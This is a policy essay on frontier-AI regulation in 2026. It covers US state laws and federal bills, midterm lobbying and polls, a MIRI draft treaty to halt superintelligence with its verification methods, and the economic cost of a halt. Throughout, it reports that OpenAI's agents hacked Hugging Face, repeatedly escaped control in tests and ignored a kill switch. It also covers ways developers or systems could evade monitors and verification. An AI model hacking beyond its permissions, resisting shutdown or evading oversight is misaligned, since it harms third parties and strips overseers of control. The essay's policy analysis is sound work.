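New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version legislators passed in June 2025 forbade the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. They dropped the ban on release and cut the fines to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident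 once the law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois lawmakers have also taken up a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

### The first test of SB 53

Pho reports that, according to the state, the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, although it was the sort of event the law might have been written for. Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained* lists the reportable incidents, which include deaths or serious injuries from loss of control, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safety controls. The second sounds like what OpenAI's agents did, but the law counts such evasion only if it materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

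In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted the law to cover models still being trained or tested, and to require developers to watch for conduct that could breach another company's security. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls OpenAI the first major laboratory to seek changes to the law. The change would close the gap in the law even if, as a cynic would say, OpenAI already expected to face such a rule.

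Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. It would have covered the breach better, because its duties began before training. Its faster reporting deadline would have made little difference, since OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, one day after tracing it to its own agents. Yearly audits might have helped more, if the auditors had noticed how weak the test environment was.

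New York cannot yet enforce its law, and California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. Instead, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls this the first state lawsuit over the AI cyberattacks. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted letters.

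OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out his company over a problem every major laboratory has identified. He promised to work with Bonta's office on safety standards for the whole industry (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for such a company, if a judge counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, but $2.5 billion if the judge counted each misled customer and there were a million of them. Bonta also wants a court order that would force OpenAI to test its models safely and give up profits from risky practices. That order could matter more than the fine, but he must first persuade a court that an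 old nuisance law covers a laboratory experiment.

Florida's attorney general, a Republican, has asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Officials of both parties are therefore trying to get some of what SB 1047 would have provided by statute through the courts instead.

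### Lobbyists and super PACs

OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from about $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though that covered all its lobbying, not just AI. AI donors put far more than either company spent on lobbying into the 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

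Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports how much money the two main networks raised before the election. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports their spending and results, though two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
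| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Main donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Anthropic, which gave half the money |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's success rate of 85% is misleading, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. If 40 of its 48 candidates had been certain to win, for example, it would have won only one of the eight races in which money could matter. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, relaying a report in WIRED, says that most of its candidates in competitive races lost. One was Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a strongly Republican state despite more than $4 million from the network.

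The network's clearest victory came in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan. The network spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. His defeat mobilised supporters of regulation, though it might have been expected to deter other legislators from regulating AI. After protests from OpenAI's staff, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

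Both networks spent mostly on primaries. An analysis by The Intercept, summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections. The Intercept attributes this to the industry pulling back when it saw how voters felt about data centres and AI. Wiener won a seat in Congress with Public First's help, as did Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law.

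Money may still have power over AI policy despite the election result. Democrats won almost everywhere for many reasons, and some candidates whom Leading the Future backed will sit in the new majority. Blocking a bill also takes far fewer allies than passing one. Public First depends on Anthropic, a frontier developer, so the rules it fights for may suit that company better than its competitors.

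### Attempts to overrule the states

Instead of fighting state bills one at a time, the industry can try to get Congress to forbid them. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried again with that year's defence bill and failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the states kept legislating.

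Trump has since hardened his position. In September 2026 he called talk of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that companies could regulate themselves and that the country would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Two weeks later Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the largest AI companies.

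The president's opposition is firm but has limits. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in March the White House sent Congress its own outline for AI legislation, covering child safety and electricity prices. Some Republicans have introduced bills to slow AI development despite his opposition.

### What the polls measure

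The same Associated Press article cites a September 2026 poll by AP and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". A random sample of 1,000 people would give a margin of error of about three percentage points, so there is little doubt that most Americans think so. The result doesn't show what they want done about it, since someone who dislikes AI-generated homework and someone who fears extinction could both give that answer.

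In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, and two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Voters in 43 cities approved restrictions on data centres. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) concludes that AI played a major role in the elections.

That may be too strong. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills. It also let voters call any number of issues a major factor. If 80% had called prices a major factor and 70% health care, AI would rank third at 56%, and it might have changed very few votes. HR NEWS notes that in other polls voters still did not rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes.

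In two polls paid for by campaigners, most Americans surveyed supported restrictions on superintelligence. YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans in September 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. It found that 63% thought regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% did not know. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The 64% therefore includes people who would accept the technology if it were proven safe and controllable.

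Neither question mentioned the drawbacks of a halt. Support would probably fall if pollsters asked about a halt that delayed new medicines by five years, or one that China refused to join, though nobody can say how far. Respondents may also have given the subject little thought beforehand, and such opinions can change quickly once both sides advertise.

The 2023 result also shows that a poll majority achieves little by itself. Allowing for the different questions, about as many people opposed superintelligence then as in 2025, and Congress did nothing. By late 2026, voters seem to care more about the subject, and legislators seem more afraid of them. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will now be more frightened of voters on this issue than of pro-AI spending.

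### Three federal bills

The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced in June 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. Large developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to independent audits. If the commerce secretary found that a model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", he could issue an emergency order suspending its development, release or internal use. This power goes well beyond SB 53. It could also be used on a research prototype that the developer never meant to sell, whereas the EU's lawyers still dispute whether EU law covers such prototypes.

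The word "imminent" would make the power hard to use, because officials would have to recognise the danger before it arrived. In July, OpenAI itself took a week to learn what its agents had done. The commerce secretary, who would hold the power, also serves in the president's cabinet and is unlikely to use it under a president who calls the danger a hoax.

In return for these duties, the original bill would override state laws on AI development for three years. Many AI safety campaigners dislike that clause. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws and to require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems with little human work. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, so the stricter bill may lose its main Republican sponsor.

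Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to what the Statement on Superintelligence demands. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the House. According to Crowell & Moring, it would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. TheWrap's *Rob Bonta* describes it as a permanent ban on both development and deployment. The difference matters because a company could use a system it never released, and a pause that ended when Congress created an agency might be short.

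The usual definition of superintelligence is hard to test, so the bill uses specific abilities as criteria instead. These include speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems, and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the AI down.

Regulators could test for these abilities, which is an advantage, but the ban's reach would depend on how many of them a system must have. If any one is enough, the ban would cover some existing models, and their owners would fight it much harder. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Tom's Hardware reports that one agent failed to respond when the company activated a kill switch. If a system must have all the abilities, a developer could stay legal by keeping its model just short on one.

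The AI Kill Switch Act is more modest. The bill, from Ted Lieu (a California Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (a Texas Republican), would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana has a rival bill that would leave control of the switch with the companies. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, quote him as saying that a broader AI bill before the midterms "would be impossible".

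A required off switch would add some protection at little cost, and it is hard to oppose. But it would not have stopped the July attack, because OpenAI did not know there was anything to switch off. It would also be useless against a system that had copied itself to other people's computers.

### Counting the votes

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. A president can veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. The table is based on every seat being filled and every member voting.

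| | Democrats | Needed to pass a bill | Needed to override a veto | Democrats' shortfall on an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House (435 seats) | At least 259 | 218 | 290 | About 31 |
| Senate (100 seats) | 56 | 60 to end debate | 67 | 11 |

To send Trump an AI bill, the Democrats would have to stay united and win over four Republican senators, or change the Senate's rule on ending debate. To override his veto, they would need 11 of the 44 Republican senators (a quarter) and about 31 of the roughly 173 House Republicans (more than a sixth).

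Republicans have broken with the White House on that scale before. In January 2021 Congress overrode Trump's veto of the annual defence bill, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. This year a committee voted almost unanimously for the AI Overwatch Act, also against his wishes. But those votes concerned the armed forces and China, on which Republicans have strong views. Only 11 members had co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act by mid-November, and a ban on superintelligence has far less Republican support than limits on selling chips to China.

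The new majority could also attach AI rules to a spending or defence bill that Trump wants to sign. He might accept a requirement for a kill switch or incident reporting that way, but he would be very unlikely to accept a halt, because he would see it as giving China the lead.

States may move faster. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won full control of six more state governments. A strict law in California or New York would affect every leading American AI company, because none could easily give up those markets. But states cannot make treaties. Only the president can negotiate one, and Congress cannot override a president who refuses to. Two-thirds of the senators voting must also approve any treaty.

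### How much of the old pessimism still holds

In 2025, California enacted SB 53, which binds frontier AI developers. The Democratic governor who signed it had vetoed its predecessor, the most serious state bill, in 2024. After that veto, and with nothing passed by Congress, it was reasonable at the end of 2024 to think that no American government would impose binding rules on frontier AI. The prediction that no politician would dare to confront the industry was even more mistaken.

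The pessimists were closer to the truth about strict rules. Newsom and Hochul both signed AI safety bills only after legislators had removed the power to keep a dangerous model off the market, and every bill that would restore such a power is still pending in Congress. Public anger has grown and opponents' political spending has proved less of a threat than it appeared, so a federal law on audits and incident reports seems possible in the next two years. A federal ban does not seem possible in that time unless Trump changes his mind, either on his own or because of another disaster.

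Disasters sometimes lead to laws. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, points out that Congress last passed several large bipartisan bills in the two years after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and the Capitol riot. A new campaign group called Irreplaceable hopes to create pressure without waiting for a disaster. In December it began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the 1980s movement to freeze nuclear arsenals. That movement drew huge crowds and won a non-binding resolution in the House, but the superpowers kept building weapons until their leaders wanted an agreement.

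The next president takes office in January 2029. If monitoring AI becomes impossible within a few years, as Miotti fears it could, a halt that has to wait for a new president may come too late to enforce.

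## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence: its rules and their verification

If a future president wants a halt, a draft treaty already exists to start from. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for some two decades, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote 15 articles, each with a commentary, and treat the numbers in them as guesses. They want the halt to last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. They admitted that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign.

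### Two governments in charge

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council. At first they would be its only members, and they would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, organise inspections and review research. Its director could change a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could join the treaty without joining the Council, and the Council could amend the treaty without their consent.

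Scher and colleagues defend this as realistic because no agreement could work without the two leading AI powers and a small group can react quickly. Unlike the NPT, the draft does not exempt the strongest states from its main limits. But the drafters do not solve a problem with the consensus rule. Any member can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but the whole Council must agree before the host is required to let inspectors in within 24 hours. As the text stands, China and the United States could each veto an inspection on their own soil. The chemical treaty, which served as the model, gives an accused state no such veto.

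### The limits on training

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer submits its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, to improve a model that already exists | Banned |

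The treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for training is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best in 2025, took about three times the ceiling, so the treaty would ban training runs of a size that developers have already completed. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, and because they expect better methods to make small runs more powerful.

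The treaty would let people keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that already exceeded its ceiling in mid-2025. The drafters accepted this because they judged that those models could do little to speed up AI research. Once a model can do more, officials would have to monitor how people use it as well as what developers train, which the drafters consider much more invasive than monitoring training alone. A treaty that took effect after the Hugging Face breach would still have let people use the models behind that breach.

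### Chips inside and outside the treaty

To enforce the ceiling, each member would have to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared building within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work. Members would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving a chip. They would have to treat a broken chip as working until officials certified its destruction.

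The treaty would also require any factory that inspectors could not monitor to stop making AI chips, and the Council could cap yearly output to prevent members from stockpiling them. Taiwan makes most AI chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts IAEA inspectors through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

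States outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need approval to buy other advanced chips. This gives them a reason to join, as the ozone treaty's trade ban did, and the incentive should be stronger here because very few countries can make such chips themselves. Outside states could still rent monitored chips in member countries unless the members decided to stop that too.

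### Sanctions, force and withdrawal

If one member accused another of cheating, the accused would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand more monitoring, make an offender hand over hardware, or call for sanctions.

Article XII also lets any member act alone against a state or group, inside or outside the treaty, if there is credible evidence that the target is working towards superintelligence. The member should normally try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and the UN Security Council first. If those fail, it may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It must state its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians where practical, take no territory and stop once the threat is gone. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

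A government that suspected its main rival would need the Council's consensus to inspect a site but not to attack it. The legal basis for an attack is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that a training run is one.

A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to disable or give up its large clusters and chipmaking machines, and it could still become a target. The drafters had North Korea's exit from the NPT in mind. The United States or China seems very unlikely to give up its chips after deciding to leave. The commentary mentions stronger measures that the treaty text omits, such as switches that let each power disable the other's clusters, or chip licences that several countries must keep renewing.

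MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the draft, describes gradual steps toward signing it. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and start tracking their own chips. Later they would set up secure communication channels, exchange information about their most powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits and test ways to check them only after these steps. MIRI argues that the political will to act often appears suddenly, for instance after a near miss.

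### Why a fixed threshold wears out

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. If developers get 40% of that in practice, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds,

or about 29,000 chip-days. That is 29 days on 1,000 chips. On 16 chips, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored, it would take about five years. Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and 50% use, which brings the total down to about 11,700 chip-days, or two years on 16 chips.

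The drafters rely on an estimate that training becomes three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a capability that initially takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take 10^24 ÷ 3^t FLOP after t years.

| Years from now | FLOP for the same capability | On 1,000 chips | On 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 29 days | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10 days | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3 days | 7 months |
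| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 1 day | 10 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 hours | 3 weeks |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 hours | 1 week |

After three years, the same capability needs 1/27 of the compute. If the ceiling stayed at 10^24 FLOP, developers could then legally build a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. After a little over four years, the capability the ceiling forbids today would need less than 10^22 FLOP, so a developer could reach it without telling anyone.

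The Technical Body could cut the ceiling by two-thirds each year. But to keep unmonitored owners as far from the ceiling as they are now, it would have to shrink the largest cluster they may own at the same rate. After three years the limit would be 16/27 of a chip, and officials would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, nearly two years of ordinary progress.

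### The ban on research

The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Members would have to forbid or supervise work on more efficient ways to train general models, on training spread over many sites, and on better AI chips. They could not fund, publish or teach forbidden research. Research on a particular use, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not make AI more capable in general. The draft's main precedent is a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons design secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. The courts have never settled whether that law violates free speech.

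Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that a ban would reduce effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, even at 10% the compute needed for a given capability would take ten years, rather than one, to fall to a third. The ceiling on compute would then stay effective for much longer. But progress might not slow in proportion, and the researchers who carried on would be the hardest to find.

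They might not need many chips either. Peter Barnett, one of the treaty's drafters, found that about half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had taken fewer than eight H100s to develop. The treaty lets anyone keep 16 unmonitored. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and a researcher with eight chips cannot find out which will fail.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

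Verification starts with finding the chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of 10,000 chips. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. A cluster of 16 chips uses about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower.

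Investigators would look for the smaller clusters through sales records, interviews with technicians and undercover operations against dealers. Sales records would be little help in finding the chips that smugglers have taken to China. The drafters want to register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. They expect registering the smallest clusters to take two years, although the treaty text allows only 120 days.

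Once the chips are in a declared building, inspectors can count them and install seals and cameras, much as they do with nuclear material. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that governments could start such inspections immediately. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive than inspections, but they need better protection against tampering before a government could trust them.

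### Checking what the chips are doing

Scher and Thiergart found that most methods of checking how owners use their chips needed years of development, but that physical access could often substitute for the missing technology.

One of the more promising methods is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the whole model, while a model that answers questions sends out only text. For a model of 100 billion two-byte numbers, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes and takes about 27 minutes on a one-gigabit-per-second line, so 10,000 exchanges would take six months. A page of text crosses the same line almost instantly. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. Developers could get round the limit if they learned to train with far fewer exchanges,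 which is one reason the draft bans research on distributed training.

Inspectors could also audit how the chips' time is used. The operator lists every job its chips have done, and the inspectors rerun some of them to check the list. In a month, a data centre with 10,000 chips provides 300,000 chip-days. A forbidden run takes 29,000, so inspectors must account for more than 90% of the time to rule one out. If a cheat could spread the run over ten such data centres, inspectors would have to account for more than 99%.

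Operators will not want foreigners to read their code and data. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a way to check compliance without letting them do so. The chips, or devices on the network cables, would produce a short coded fingerprint of the data that passes through them. Nobody could work out the data from the fingerprint, but if the operator later submitted different data, it would not match the fingerprint. The operator would send the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded, where computers would test it against the rules and release only the result.

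Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. They make the pessimistic assumptions that algorithms will improve quickly and that scattered sites will train models efficiently. Devices on the network might take only months to develop and install, while new security features inside chips would take years. But the plan needs a neutral data centre secure enough to resist the best American and Chinese hackers, and they list how to build one among the problems that still need research. Scher is one of the study's 27 authors, so it is not fully independent support for the treaty.

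Until such tools are ready, the draft requires members to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot verify. That would make the treaty enforceable sooner but increase the economic loss.

### Watching the researchers

The 2026 paper lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on research. Governments could use some of them now, including protection for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and written statements from several employees that their company is obeying the rules. Governments could also pay whistleblowers. The American securities regulator gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Officials could station auditors inside AI companies, as the United States stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Other methods need more work. For example, AI systems could search a company's code and report only violations, but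 a clever developer might fool them. The paper also lists lie detectors, though scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

A secret project is easier to expose if it employs many people. If each member of a team independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a team of 100 would have a 63% chance of being exposed that year, and a team of ten less than 10%. AI systems that can do research would make small teams much more productive. Scher expects such systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and possibly all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect. A violator would then need little except chips, so he considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

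Governments would have to look for such sites mainly by spying. The draft forbids members to interfere with one another's satellites and other means of surveillance, as several Cold War treaties did. The United States and China would each run their own verification and receive everything the inspectors collected. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but a defector may come forward late, as happened with the Soviet germ-weapons programme.

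### Secret projects and open breakouts

The enforcement objection is strongest for a secret state project. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could pass the 10^24 ceiling in about seven hours. Superintelligence would presumably take much more computation, but nobody knows how much. Scher and colleagues reply that a large project needs electricity, builders and engineers, which leave traces, and that large secret AI facilities probably did not exist when they wrote. Their reply is mainly an argument for acting early. They admit that leaders may one day have to choose between the risk that a rival is cheating and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

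A member could also expel the inspectors and openly use the chips it already has. If governments had destroyed the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The drafters decided against destroying them because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. That seems reasonable, but keeping the chips means other members might have only weeks to react.

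### Surveillance and concentration of power

The research ban would let officials question scientists, track their employment and perhaps monitor their work computers. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He prefers automated checks that pass a case to a human only when something looks wrong. Such limits would help much less in China than in a country whose courts can enforce them.

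Scher and colleagues answer the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that, without the treaty, a company could build a superintelligence that obeyed it, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. This is a good answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. It is less convincing to people who doubt that, because the treaty gives two governments authority over a whole industry and the power to rewrite the rules for every other member. The drafters could give the other members a vote on amendments, though decisions would then take longer.

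### War over enforcement

The drafters argue that a state that believed a rival was about to build superintelligence might attack with or without a treaty, and that agreed rules would make an attack less likely and easier to contain. They cite the 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, though the bombing made inspection there harder. Evidence that seems credible can also be wrong, as it was in Iraq. And a promise not to retaliate would mean little if the target were China or the United States.

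Some strategists would rely on the threat of attack without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by hacking and then, if that failed, by striking data centres. The expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying. The paper recommends that governments make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centres far from cities. Scher's team doesn't require distance from cities in its treaty because it expects members could usually shut down a data centre without much harm to its surroundings.

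Deterrence requires no agreement or foreign inspectors, so it largely avoids the political objection. But without an agreed limit such as 10^24 FLOP, each state would have to judge from outside when a rival had gone too far. A rival that advanced gradually might never provoke a response, and a false alarm could start a war. Sabotage also becomes less useful as the compute needed for a given capability falls, because small hidden clusters are hard to find and hit. Inspectors under a treaty would also struggle to find small clusters, but they could identify some false alarms before anyone attacked.

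### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the aim of both plans. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that governments should make society better at withstanding harm instead of trying to stop powerful AI from spreading. They think non-proliferation gets harder every year because training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, as the compute example also shows. They argue that enforcing it would require intrusive controls and leave AI in a few hands, so that a single failure or abuse could affect everyone.

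They would put the defences where the harm happens. A model that writes persuasive emails cannot distinguish advertisers from fraudsters, but an email provider can filter out the fraud. Software companies can use AI to find and repair weaknesses before criminals exploit them.

Scher and colleagues agree that a ban is not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology, but they argue that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, are much cheaper to carry out than to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, as they may in cybersecurity, attackers could have the advantage for a while.

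The two sides disagree mostly about superintelligence itself. Email filters and software patches would not stop a system that could outwit the people who maintain them, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would ever have to give a system that much power. They have the better case on the misuse of existing models, because a treaty that leaves those models in use cannot prevent their misuse. Governments could negotiate a halt and pay for better defences at the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor would still object that non-proliferation weakens defenders by keeping good models from them, but this draft would do so less than most because people could keep the models they already have.

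## What a halt would cost

The losses from a halt might outweigh its benefits, even if inspectors could enforce it. Governments would have to pay for verification, and companies would lose some of what they have invested in data centres. The economy might grow more slowly, and new medicines and other benefits would arrive later. The losses from slower growth and delayed benefits are probably much larger than the others, and they are the hardest to estimate.

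### Inspectors and data centres

Existing agencies give some idea of what verification would cost to run. Nuclear safeguards and the chemical weapons inspectorate together cost about €230 million a year. At ten times that cost, AI inspection would come to about €2.3 billion a year. The multiple is a guess, because nobody has yet built the neutral data centre or the secure chips that some verification plans require.

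Much more money is at stake in the data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Some of that is not for AI, and a halt would not make the rest worthless, because MIRI's draft treaty lets owners keep running existing models. Suppose $800 billion of the two years' spending went on AI and a halt cut its value by a quarter. The owners would take a one-time loss of $200 billion, less than 1% of a year's American output. Much of that loss would be profit they had expected from better models, so adding it to the cost of slower growth would count some of it twice.

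### Growth and medicine that arrive later

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models the trade-off between growth and the risk of extinction. He supposes that AI might raise American growth from its usual 2% a year to 10%, a deliberately generous figure. Consumption is about $40,000 per person, so a year's delay would cost each American roughly $3,200 a year in forgone consumption. If AI added only one percentage point to growth, the loss would be about $400 a year.

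*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) reports that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, which is close to the most deaths that a year's delay could cause. A delay would cause that many only if superintelligence could prevent nearly all deaths soon after it arrived, but new treatments normally have to go through long trials and then reach patients around the world.

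### How much risk is growth worth?

In Jones's simpler model, society chooses how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. Each year raises consumption by g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Society should stop when

v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A typical American value is $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. That is about six times annual consumption, so v is 6 today, and it rises as people get richer.

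How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ = 1 and a quarter as much if γ = 2.

If growth (g) is 10% a year and the yearly risk of extinction (δ) is 1%, society should stop when the value of a year of life (v) reaches 10. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set at 1, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is about 1.57. That takes 4.5 years, and the total risk of extinction is about 4%. With γ = 1, v rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. But if the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5, and v is already higher than that, so society should not run the AI at all, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3.

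Jones also built a more detailed model in which society either adopts AI, with a one-time risk of extinction at the start, or never adopts it. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting in this model.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

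When γ is 2 or more, consumption can improve a person's life only up to a limit, so even unlimited wealth justifies little risk. Longer lives justify far more risk, because extra years do not lose value in this model the way extra income does. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year would double life expectancy to 200 years. The strongest economic argument against a halt is therefore that it could delay medical advances that extend life.

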